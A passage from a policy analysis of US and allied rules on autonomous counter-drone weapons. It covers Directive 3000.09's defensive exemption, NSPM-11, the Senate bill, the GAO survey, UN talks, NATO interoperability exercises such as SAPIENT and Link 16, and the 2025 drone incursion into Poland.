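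Approving targets as a group raises a similar question. The directive counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, so one approval could cover five tracks that an operator has seen. A type of target does not count as a group, so approving "all Shaheds in this sector" would make the weapon autonomous. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives, and finds it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. Attack drones that split up on their way to different targets would pose the same problem for interceptors.

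The exemption's other weakness is that the directive does not define "local". Mistaken fire from a gun is limited by the gun's range, but an interceptor that flies for an hour can reach airspace its operator has not checked.

The exemption covers only the senior review. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgement, and the department must document why each one is exempt. Commanders may not switch an exempt weapon to another use without approval. An interceptor approved for guarding a base would therefore need a senior review before a unit sent it out to select and attack trucks autonomously.

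### What officials say about the loop

The official's statement to NOTUS is wrong as a description of the directive, which defines weapons that select and engage targets without further human action and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have been describing how the forces currently work. The statement would be true of the directive if "in the loop" only meant that a person activates the weapon, but that meaning would also cover a Phalanx left to fire automatically all night.

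In a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV, a Pentagon official goes further, saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The older software in Phalanx and Patriot can do both in automatic mode, so the statement is true only if "AI" excludes that software. To learn what a particular system does, a member of Congress or an allied government should ask which modes it has and which of them crews may use.

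### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. As far as is publicly known, the department had not announced a new version by early December. An unpublished update may exist, but the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

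The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) leaves the human-judgement standard in place but does not repeat it. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving individual shots.

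A week later, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries, which might then restrict American bases or overflights. He added that an adversary could deliberately provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked Hegseth six questions, including whether allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the following week that Gallego had not heard back.

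His concern about bases is reasonable, because counter-drone weapons are often near allied troops and civil air routes. But loosening senior review would change little for most supervised base defences, which are already exempt from it. Weaker testing or training requirements would affect them much more. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the study of aircraft identification, told NOTUS that he was less worried about an update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He did want Congress to set out in law the human role in decisions to use force.

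Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text on 10 June that would write the directive's review process and human-judgement standard into law. Systems would have to let people supervise and intervene, fall back to manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

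The Senate text would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could supply some of the evidence that investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot accidents lacked, especially if crews reported the wrong labels they caught in time. The bill's future was uncertain in the summer. Jack Reed, one of the two senators whose proposal it largely follows, is now in line to chair the committee in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

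### The targeting doctrine and the GAO's survey

In April 2026 the Pentagon had already revised a separate document, its joint targeting doctrine, which lays out how the forces decide what to fire at. The new edition is unclassified but unpublished. According to the Bloomberg story, a chapter on the future predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

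Automatic ship guns have long worked this way, and the doctrine suggests that the Pentagon expects this to spread to other kinds of targeting. The quoted sentences are a forecast and do not authorise any particular weapon. Other passages warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keep commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

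On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how well Pentagon AI developers follow existing guidelines. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to an NPR report in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use.

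It is partly good news that six teams found risks, since testing is meant to find them. The three teams that did not know about monitoring are more worrying for counter-drone systems, because these systems' error rates change with local traffic and the enemy's tactics. But the sample was only ten projects, some at an early stage, and it included surveillance and decision tools as well as target recognition. The survey was also about a 2021 memo that the GAO's review director distinguished from a binding instruction, so the answers do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09.

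The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to define the responsibilities of its oversight body, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### NATO, Britain and the UN talks

NATO's position is more general than the American directive. Its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to clear human responsibility for AI and to systems that people can disengage or deactivate if the systems behave in unintended ways, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

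Britain's 2022 defence policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can take the form of real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. A British commander could therefore control an automatic gun by restricting where, when and at what it fires.

Some allies want binding international rules. Belgium was one of seven countries that proposed negotiating them before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, counts around 100 countries in favour of binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Accounts of the French and German positions conflict.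 According to the newsletter Banner & Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, NPR listed both among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while The Guardian listed them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

The conference took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether it would be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block the result.

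The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that participants in the debate define autonomous weapons by what they do, which is to select and engage targets without human intervention. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition as well as an attacking drone does. Governments that want to treat defensive systems more leniently will have to say so in the rules or narrow the definition.

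The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A gun that fires only at drones would probably be legal under such rules, with restrictions. But the Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, which could affect recognition software if its makers cannot say how often it mistakes other aircraft for attack drones.

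### Whether defence should have lighter rules

The case for lighter rules is stronger for counter-drone weapons than for most other autonomous weapons. Many of their targets have nobody on board, so a correct interception kills no one in the air. People may also have too little time to act. In the earlier example, one operator had time to approve two engagements against jet-powered drones. If ten drones arrived together and the operator had to approve each engagement individually, eight would get through.

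However, crewed aircraft use the same airspace. The directive's exemption covers "materiel targets", which its wording does not limit to uncrewed aircraft, and it applies regardless of how many airliners or friendly helicopters are nearby. Commanders have to manage the risk to those aircraft through rules of engagement, airspace restrictions and the weapons control status.

Automatic fire can be the safer choice in closed airspace but reckless beside an open airport, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that automatic fire engages the eight remaining drones and stops 70% of them, or 5.6 on average, and that every ten drones that get through kill one person. Automatic fire would then save 0.56 lives per attack. But if it also shot down an airliner with 176 people on board, as many as died on PS752, in more than about one attack in 314, it would kill more people than it saved. The numbers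 for the drones are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to a similar contrast.

Even a successful interception over a city can kill people on the ground with falling debris. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence, so its rules on precautions and excessive civilian harm also apply to air defence.

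Counter-drone technology can also be used to attack targets on the ground. An interceptor that recognises a Shahed in a camera image would need different training data to recognise a truck, and perhaps a different warhead to destroy one. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though their operators still make the final decision. Inspecting such a drone would show what it is able to do but would not show how a unit will use it.

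The American exemption depends on a weapon's intended use. This works as long as commanders keep to that use, but other governments would find it hard to check whether they do. A treaty could more easily give special treatment to fixed guns and ship defences, because their position and range limit what they can attack. Free-flying interceptors would need limits on area and flight time, and records of the targets each one selected. Such limits would barely affect the defence of an air base, but would hinder a force that wants interceptors to patrol along a whole front.

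### Human control or human command

Campaigners have long demanded "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bode and Watts's conditions for meaningful human control include being able to question the machine's output. These conditions would improve on a simple approval button, but in a mass attack nobody can examine every track closely enough to meet them.

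The phrase "meaningful human command", which entered the debate in 2026, suggests a different test. On its natural reading, a commander must make an informed decision about where, when and against what the weapon may fire, and remain answerable for the result. A ship's captain could meet this test by checking that no friendly aircraft are near, then switching a Phalanx to automatic for ten minutes during a missile attack.

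The accidents give some support to both ideas. A command standard fits the Tornado case better, because a stricter approval rule for the operator would not have corrected the earlier decisions behind that accident. Control at the moment of firing mattered more in the Gettysburg case, where an order could still have stopped the second missile.

Under a command standard, a signature on a standing order could be mistaken for a decision. A commander who permits automatic fire at six in the evening cannot know that a friendly drone will return without IFF at three in the morning. The standard would be stronger if each permission expired after a set time or whenever the air picture, flight plan or IFF status changed, so that someone had to renew it with current information. For a fast mass attack, this is more practical than approving every track, but it does not replace an operator who can stop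 a mistaken shot.

### Who may order a drone shot down in peacetime

Outside a war, American forces at home need a legal exception before they shoot down a drone or take over its radio link, because federal law makes it a crime to destroy an aircraft or intercept certain communications. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (10 U.S.C. § 130i) provides an exception until the end of 2030.

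Under this section, the secretary of defence may authorise service members, civilian employees and trained contractors with security duties to act against a drone that threatens a "covered facility or asset" in the United States. They may track the drone, warn its operator, jam it, seize it or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. The covered sites serve listed missions such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence and special operations. The secretary can add other closed military sites after certifying them individually. Guidance must give due consideration to injuries and property damage, and to warning the drone's operator first when practicable and safe. The department must coordinate with the aviation authorities on anything that could affect air safety.

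Hegseth gave local commanders more freedom to act against drones in December 2025. According to the Department of War's *Fact Sheet* on the new policy, they may act beyond the fence around an installation, and the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders consider all the circumstances when judging whether a drone is a threat. The department's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* states that unauthorised surveillance of a protected site now counts as a threat. A commander may therefore stop an unarmed drone. Commanders can decide quickly under this policy, but two of them could reasonably treat the same hobby drone differently.

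The counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 mainly concerns how quickly the forces can obtain equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials who approve counter-drone systems must treat delays as operational risks. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that these officials must explain any denial in writing. They should generally complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and reuse earlier test results for comparable decisions. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons, including those under section 130i.

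A corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mostly changed the route for legal paperwork. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), completed reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the legal adviser of JIATF 401, the counter-drone task force. The copy also instructs officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Reusing tests can save months when two sites are alike, but it could mislead if an approval for a remote desert base carried over to a base beside an airport, where the same classifier would produce many more false "hostile" labels.

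Neither section 130i nor the memorandum settles whether a machine may fire without human approval. The statute authorises people to act, and Directive 3000.09 governs the weapon they use. To switch on an automatic gun, a commander in Virginia would need a site and a threat that the statute covers, and a weapon that the department had approved for that use.

Recent laws in Romania and Lithuania, on NATO's eastern flank, apply across national airspace rather than to a list of sites. Romania's Law 73/2025 allows the armed forces to destroy drones that fly illegally in its airspace and, as a last resort, crewed aircraft. Lithuania's parliament voted in September 2025, two weeks after Russian drones entered Poland, to let the army shoot down drones that violate its airspace. A drone crossing empty farmland can therefore be a lawful target in either country, whereas section 130i in the United States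 would apply only if the drone threatened a protected site. Section 130i also covers only uncrewed aircraft, so a US operator who is unsure whether anyone is on board cannot rely on it to fire.

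## Allied exercises and drone incursions as tests of connected defences

When a drone flies across a border, the radar that detects it first may belong to one country and the nearest weapon to another. NATO has run exercises for years to test whether equipment from different countries and manufacturers can work together. The exercises show that the equipment can exchange data, sometimes as soon as someone plugs it in. The organisers have published much less about how quickly or reliably the connected equipment stops drones.

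### One track across a border

Suppose a radar in one country detects a drone flying at 185 km/h towards a neighbouring country, where an interceptor crew is waiting. The radar's software has to send the track in a format that the crew's computer can read, with position, height, speed and time in fields that both systems interpret the same way. Without a common format, engineers have to write a translation program for each pair of systems, or an operator has to read out the drone's position over the phone.

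Both countries also need the same clock and the same map grid. The drone covers 51 metres a second, so a clock error of 10 seconds puts its reported position off by about 500 metres. A radar misaligned by one degree adds an error of 700 metres at a range of 40 km.

The neighbour's radar then detects the drone too. Software compares the two tracks and merges them if their positions, speeds and directions are close enough. If it merges only tracks within 500 metres of each other, and the errors have put these two 800 metres apart, the air picture shows two drones instead of one. The crew may waste an interceptor on the duplicate. A wider limit would remove more duplicates, but it could also merge two drones flying side by side and leave one without an interceptor.

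Duplicate tracks are most dangerous when the aircraft is friendly. A drone that belongs to the neighbour may answer the neighbour's IFF challenge and be labelled friendly, but the foreign radar may lack the right codes and report the same drone as "unknown". Software that merges the two tracks needs a rule that gives the IFF reply priority. If the tracks stay separate, a crew under "weapons free" may fire at the one marked "unknown".

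The countries also have to agree on what track labels mean. Link 16, NATO's main data link for air defence, uses "suspect" where an older link used "unknown, assumed enemy", the label the Vincennes crew gave to the Iranian airliner. A crew that receives a "hostile" track needs to know whether the sender applied strict criteria or used the word for anything without a flight plan.

The first country must also be willing to release its data, which may reveal its radars' locations and range. On an encrypted network, it must share the keys too. Somebody needs the authority to fire in the airspace where the interceptor will meet the drone. At 185 km/h, the drone covers the last 3 km to the border in 58 seconds, and then another country's law and rules of engagement apply. A network can deliver an order within that minute, but governments have to agree beforehand who may give it.

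### Link 16 and SAPIENT

*Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (Air Land Sea Application Center, 2000), an American military handbook, describes how Link 16 works. The network divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots, and planners decide which participants transmit in each. One participant supplies the reference time, but the network can run for hours without that participant. The radios change frequency 77,000 times a second in a secret pattern, which makes them hard to jam. Their range is limited to the line of sight, so a unit behind a hill needs another unit to relay its messages.

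A Link 16 track has a number, a position on a worldwide grid and an identity, and can include the aircraft's type, activity and nationality. It also has a quality score from 0 to 15. The top score requires accuracy better than 50 feet (15 metres), while 0 marks a track that is not in real time. A crew can use the score to judge whether a track is good enough to guide an interceptor or only to point a camera.

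To limit duplicates, not every unit that holds a track reports it. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff guidance, rules on responsibility and track-matching software determine which unit reports. When a fighter reports a target, its controller tries to match it with existing tracks and creates a new track if none fits. If the controller misses a match, the target gets a duplicate track. Participants also broadcast their own positions and identities, which can do a lot to prevent friendly fire. But small drones seldom carry Link 16 radios, and the Gettysburg shot down a jet even though both were on the link.

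SAPIENT usually works at a lower level, connecting the radars, cameras and jammers around one site. The name stands for Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has developed it since 2013. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) sets out a version that the British Standards Institution has since replaced with its own edition, BSI Flex 335.

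Under the 2023 SAPIENT specification, each device first registers what it can detect, how large its errors are and which coordinates it uses. All devices synchronise with a central clock. Sensors then send short detection reports instead of raw video, and a decision-making module merges the reports into tracks and sends back tasks, such as looking more closely at an object. Software generates most tasks automatically, but an operator can override it, for example when a person has to control an effector. SAPIENT can therefore carry messages for systems with or without a human in the loop, and the system's builder decides which.

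The specification's list of object labels is not binding, so two manufacturers could both comply with the specification while one reports a "fixed-wing drone" and the other uses a broader category. The British government's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, also warns that AI in the sensors can produce false alarms and errors, which the merging software has to resolve.

SAPIENT's status in NATO is less settled than some descriptions suggest. *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard* (Savage, 2023) reported plans for a formal standardisation agreement, which 14 countries would have to approve in a process starting in 2024. The British guidance now refers to a standardisation recommendation, which is weaker. Defence Online (2026) argues that this recommendation is already becoming a de facto requirement for suppliers. But according to Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights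 Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*, SAPIENT was still going through NATO's approval process after an exercise in August 2026.

### What the interoperability exercises measured

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs the Technical Interoperability Exercises (TIE) in the Netherlands. Companies connect their sensors, jammers and command software to a NATO network, and engineers check how well the equipment exchanges data while drones fly a series of scenarios. Equipment that does well can go on to Baltic Trust, an exercise in Latvia where soldiers use it. Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future capabilities, runs a parallel series called Crucible.

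| Exercise | Scale | What the organisers or press reported |
|---|---|---|
| TIE21, November 2021 | About 70 systems | More than 70 connections through SAPIENT; most systems could not pick out all the drones in a simulated swarm of 250 |
| TIE23, September 2023 | About 70 systems | SAPIENT delivered sensor data to 12 command applications |
| Crucible 1-26, Romania, April 2026 | About 215 systems, 500 people | Successful interceptions, but no hit rate |
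| TIE26, May 2026 | More than 60 systems, 40 command applications | Criteria for evaluation, but no scores |
| Baltic Trust 26, Latvia, August 2026 | About 650 people from 24 countries | A list of what engineers measured, but no figures |

The most specific results are from 2021. Defense Advancement's *NATO Trials Dstl Standard for Counter-Drone Systems* reports that SAPIENT connected 17 sensor modules from different manufacturers to 7 decision-making modules, in some cases with no integration time. Eurasia Review describes the reported "more than 70 connections" as more than 70 different systems. However, one module can have several connections, so 17 sensor modules and 7 decision-making modules can form up to 119 pairs.

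Mönch's *SAPIENT* reports that most systems in the exercise lumped the 250 drones together instead of detecting each one, a problem that a common format can't solve. If 250 drones appear as 50 tracks and the defender sends one interceptor at each track, 200 drones are left without an interceptor. Sharing the tracks would give an ally the same wrong count. Sensors may have improved since 2021, and a published result from a similar test would show by how much.

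NCIA's *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026) lists sensible criteria for TIE26, including track stability, identification quality and the effectiveness of the whole engagement sequence. At Baltic Trust, engineers measured detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy, according to NCIA (2026). Captain Joe Pisoni, the American officer who directs the Crucible series, said there that "technical interoperability is only the starting point". One British manufacturer claims its system merged data from six other companies' sensors at the exercise, but has not said how many duplicate or false tracks remained.

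The Crucible events have moved from one site to several. *From Experimentation to Capability* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) describes how companies and soldiers in Romania joined radars, microphones, jammers and weapons into a single defence within a 2.5 km area. The June event in Finland linked teams at several locations. *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) names companies' growing willingness to cooperate as one of the most encouraging outcomes. This willingness matters for later work, but it doesn't measure how well the defence performed.

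A few results are public because journalists attended the tests. Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) reports on demonstrations at the Sēlija range in May, where light rain reduced visibility. The Kreuger 100 interceptor hit its target on the first attempt, missed on the second and hit on the third. An interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser failed once and later succeeded. Two hits in three attempts are statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The demonstrations also tested individual interceptors more than the connections between countries' defences.

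### The October trials in Latvia

In the second half of October 2026, NATO combined three sets of trials in Latvia on communications, targeting and counter-drone defence. They ended with an event called FUSE, and NATO's programme lists 29 and 30 October as its days for distinguished visitors. Major General Arnoud Stallmann said in IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* that more than 30 countries and more than 100 companies took part. UA.News' *NATO begins testing new defense technologies in Latvia* (2026) had earlier reported nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries. The country counts may differ because a country can send officers without sending a company.

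Adevărul's *NATO testează utilizarea rețelelor 5G pentru detectarea dronelor* reports that engineers connected Maven, an American system for managing military information, to a national command system within hours, and used AI to translate between incompatible data formats. They also tried to detect drones using signals from ordinary 5G phone masts that the drones reflect, and tested automatic switching between radio, satellite and other links during jamming. The Maven connection time is a rough result, and NATO is still assessing how well the 5G method works.

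The best-known number from the trials is a goal. NATO Allied Command Transformation says its Next Generation Targeting project "will reduce" the delay from information to decision by more than 50%, but the command doesn't give the present delay, define when it starts and ends, or report a measurement. Halving the delay would save five minutes if it is now 10 minutes, but only 15 seconds if it is the 30 seconds of machine processing in the earlier example. Saving those 15 seconds could let one operator approve engagements against three jet-powered drones instead of two. It is also unclear how far the goal applies to air defence, because UA.News describes this part of the trials as technology for deep strikes.

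Counting interceptions needs similar care. Cazalet's photograph in *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (2026) shows a replica Shahed still gliding and losing height after an interceptor hit it. An organiser could record this as a success, even though a real Shahed might still have carried its warhead to a town.

After the event, NATO said it would assess the findings and identify the remaining problems. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of its Military Committee, expects units on the eastern flank to have a multinational chain linking sensors to weapons against drone swarms "next year", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*.

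### The eastern-flank network and the Dutch test

NATO also plans a permanent network from northern Finland to the Black Sea, called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. It would connect thousands of drones, sensors and satellites, according to a Politico report relayed by Știrile ProTV. Its data backbone, still in development, joins incompatible command systems from several allied countries and passes sensor data to command centres in real time. Software could fly the drones through the routine parts of a mission, but people would still choose the targets.

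Parts of this network have already been tested in exercises. In Flytrap 5.0, which began in Lithuania on 30 April 2026, American and British soldiers used more than 50 technologies on a combined data network against a live opposing force, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Defeating the Swarm* (2026). An opposing force that reacts is a better test than a target on a fixed course, but the exercise involved only two close allies and a squadron-sized unit. Sada El-Balad's *الناتو يعزز قدراته لمواجهة الطائرات المسيرة خلال تدريبات في لاتفيا* (2026) reports that NATO's Land Command said it had also integrated the data backbone with counter-drone networks at Baltic Trust.

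In late September 2026, Intelic, an Amsterdam software company with a €30 million contract to upgrade Dutch air defences, tested a complete engagement at a disused airbase by the North Sea. Military Times reports that Intelic's program, Nexus, used radars, cameras and other sensors from several companies to identify an approaching object as an attack. A reconnaissance drone then checked the object with image recognition. A person approved the launch of an interceptor drone, which hit the target.

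The reconnaissance drone's camera, like the one on MaXon's interceptor, could reveal that a radar track was mislabelled. But the drone has to be near the target already, and few small drones could keep up with a jet flying at 400 km/h. Intelic has not said how long the check took.

The company's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said that the process could be fully autonomous. The software may be capable of that, but the test had a person in the loop, so it did not measure how often Nexus would fire at the wrong aircraft without one. One of the company's engineers said that replacing phone calls and chat messages saves minutes between detection and firing, which is plausible for Ukrainian units that still pass on targets that way. The reported test involved a single mock target, and every part of the system was controlled from one panel, so nobody had to decide what data to release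 or whose commander could order the launch.

### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, drones flew into Poland. h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026) notes that the Polish government later counted 21, while other sources give about two dozen or more than 30. Searchers found wreckage up to nearly 300 km from the eastern border. At 185 km/h, a drone takes more than an hour and a half to fly that far, so the need to decide within seconds can't explain why one got that far.

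Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off to intercept the drones. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said that Italian early-warning aircraft, a NATO tanker and German Patriot batteries also took part. Three drones crossed near the village of Wyryki, and Poland's operational commander ordered them destroyed, according to NV's *Через рік після російської атаки. У Польщі закрили справу про влучання ракети* (2026).

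The jets fired three missiles in the area. One, an AIM-9X from a Dutch F-35, hit the roof of a house and exploded. It damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars but injured nobody. Early press reports blamed a Polish F-16. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione* (2026) reports that Polish officers did not know at first which country's jet had fired the missile, because F-16s and F-35s carry the same missiles.

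Prosecutors closed the case a year later because the commander and the pilots had acted within their powers. They have not said publicly whether the missile missed or malfunctioned. The news site Onet had reported a technical fault shortly after launch. The Polish military confirmed shooting down several drones that night, but the prosecutors' public findings don't match missiles to drones, so it is impossible to calculate a hit rate.

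The air-to-air missiles these jets carry cost from several hundred thousand to more than a million dollars each, far more than the drones. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called this way of stopping drones "absolutely not sustainable", according to the Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution*. Poland also temporarily closed four airports, including Warsaw's largest.

The incident provides better evidence about authority than about data sharing. A Polish commander gave an order, a Dutch pilot carried it out, and prosecutors found that both had acted lawfully. Most of the files are secret, so the public does not know how well the allies shared tracks, which sensor first detected each drone, whether the air picture contained duplicates, or whether some drones went undetected. The confusion over who had hit the house suggests one gap in data sharing, since a joint log of Link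 16 engagement reports could have shown which jet had fired and when.

A NATO fighter also ended a later incursion, shooting down a drone over Latvia on the last day of Baltic Trust 26 after Russian jamming had pushed the drone off course, according to Kurir's *NATO ISPROBAO SPECIJALNO BRITANSKO ORUŽJE Saveznici iznenadili Ruse na istoku Evrope* (2026). It was the second such incursion that week. Soldiers from 24 countries were practising with counter-drone equipment in Latvia at the time, but equipment on a training range may be far from a drone's route.

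Poland has since used advance permission to save time. Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026, the commander authorised F-16 pilots to shoot down a fast object if it crossed the border from Ukraine. The object hit the ground 4 km short of the border. At 400 km/h, it would have crossed 36 seconds later, which would have left little time to request permission.

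### Jamming, surprise and disputed authority

Crews in a planned trial know roughly when and where the drones will come. In Romania, NATO Allied Command Transformation itself controlled the target drones, which imitated Russian tactics, according to its *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026). Most objects over a test range may also be targets. With few friendly or civil aircraft present, the classifier in the earlier example would produce almost no false "hostile" labels, so a trial can make it look much safer than it would be on an ordinary night.

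NATO exposes equipment to jamming in exercises and trials. The teams in Finland worked amid real jamming and false navigation signals, and the October trials tested backup links. But engineers at a trial can repair a connection and start again, which they may not be able to do during an attack. An attacker can also choose when to strike and change frequencies after seeing how the defence responds.

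Disputes over authority are the hardest problem to reproduce in an exercise. Before a trial begins, the host country closes the airspace, and the organisers agree on who may fire and what data each participant will share. Participants therefore do not have to decide whether to fire a missile that could land in a neighbouring country's town, or persuade a ministry in the middle of the night to release tracks from a secret radar.

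Organisers could test some of this by cutting a link without notice, sending a friendly drone home with its IFF switched off, or having one country's officer refuse permission halfway through an attack. They would need to count duplicate tracks and mistaken engagements as well as hits. Timing each decision before and after they connect the new software would also give NATO the baseline that its 50% goal lacks.

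## The case for and against shared standards and data

Allies can share four things in counter-drone defence: a message format, a live air picture, data for training recognition software, and rules on what a person must decide before a weapon fires. A country can accept one and refuse the rest. For instance, Britain publishes its SAPIENT message format for anyone to use, but this does not oblige it to share what its radars detect.

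Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe* (2025), published nine days after Copenhagen airport had to close for several hours, argues that the international reach of drones makes European cooperation essential. That reach is a good reason for neighbouring countries to share warnings, but a weaker reason for them to adopt the same recognition software or laws on the use of force.

### Common message formats

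Connecting 20 kinds of sensor to 10 command programs takes 200 translation programs if every pair needs its own, but only 30 adapters if they all use one format. Anika Kempter, an engineer at Intelic, a Dutch company that sells software for connecting drone systems, told Military Times that Europe has more than 700 drone manufacturers and that their products need "connecting tissue". Fakti.bg's *Europe lags behind in drone development* reports that the European Defence Agency counts only about 200 companies working on drones and defences against them, but even that is too many to connect pair by pair.

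A common format also lets a buyer replace one maker's radar and keep the rest of the system. The British defence ministry cites this as a reason for adopting SAPIENT. In March 2026 the ministry signed a declaration of intent with the Pentagon to set common data standards for counter-drone systems. *Pentagon, UK MOD to Establish Common Data Standards for Counter-Drone Technologies* (Collins, 2026) reports that JIATF 401, the US counter-drone task force, will require every system entering its marketplace to meet the new standard. The marketplace already listed more than 1,600 systems and components. The Army planned to bring five more countries into the effort.

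The main objection is that standards change more slowly than drones. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades but its software has to change within days or hours. SAPIENT's slow progress through NATO approval supports this view. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, wants counter-drone design cycles "in weeks, not months" (The Brussels Times, *EU and Ukraine join forces to fast-track drone defence innovation*, 2026).

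A standard that covers only message formats should go out of date more slowly than the equipment. *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* explains that SAPIENT defines the messages components exchange and leaves their inner workings to the makers. The same messages can report the position and speed of a jet-powered drone, and a supplier can add a new object type without waiting for a new format. The objection that standards go out of date is much stronger against a standard that prescribes particular equipment or a fixed list of targets.

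Common formats have the best evidence of the four kinds of sharing. They have connected different makers' equipment at several NATO exercises. Dutch forces used SAPIENT-compliant systems to intercept "numerous" unauthorised drones at the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, according to *Security breach averted*, a British government account. The account does not show that equipment from a single supplier would have done worse. Even the British guidance lists convenience, performance and technical support as possible advantages of buying from one supplier.

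### One "hostile" label, two rules

Two systems can exchange a label without error even when their users understand it differently. For example, countries A and B might use the same format, but A labels a track "hostile" when its software classifies it as hostile, while B also requires a person to see the aircraft, through a camera or from a cockpit.

The earlier example, with 20 hostile tracks and 2,000 friendly or civil ones, shows how much this matters. A uses the classifier's labels unchanged, while B adds the operator's check described there.

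| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for "hostile" | Software classification | Software classification and a person who has seen the aircraft |
| Correct labels | 19 | 18 |
| Wrong labels | 20 | 2 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 51% | 10% |

Now A sends its labels to B. A crew in B may fire at hostile tracks under "weapons tight", and is used to the hostile label being right nine times out of ten. If the crew fires at all of A's hostile tracks without checking, it will fire at 20 friendly or civil aircraft instead of 2. It will have fired on A's lower standard of proof, though nobody in B knowingly broke a rule.

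When B instead shares its labels with A, the risk is delay. B's labels are more reliable than A's, but a track stays "unknown" until somebody in B has looked at it. A crew in A may therefore wait for a label on a drone that its own rules would already have allowed it to attack.

A few extra fields would let the receiving crew apply its own country's rule.

| Field | Example | What the receiving crew can learn from it |
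|---|---|---|
| Source | Radar and software, no camera | What the identification rests on, and whether two reports come from the same sensor |
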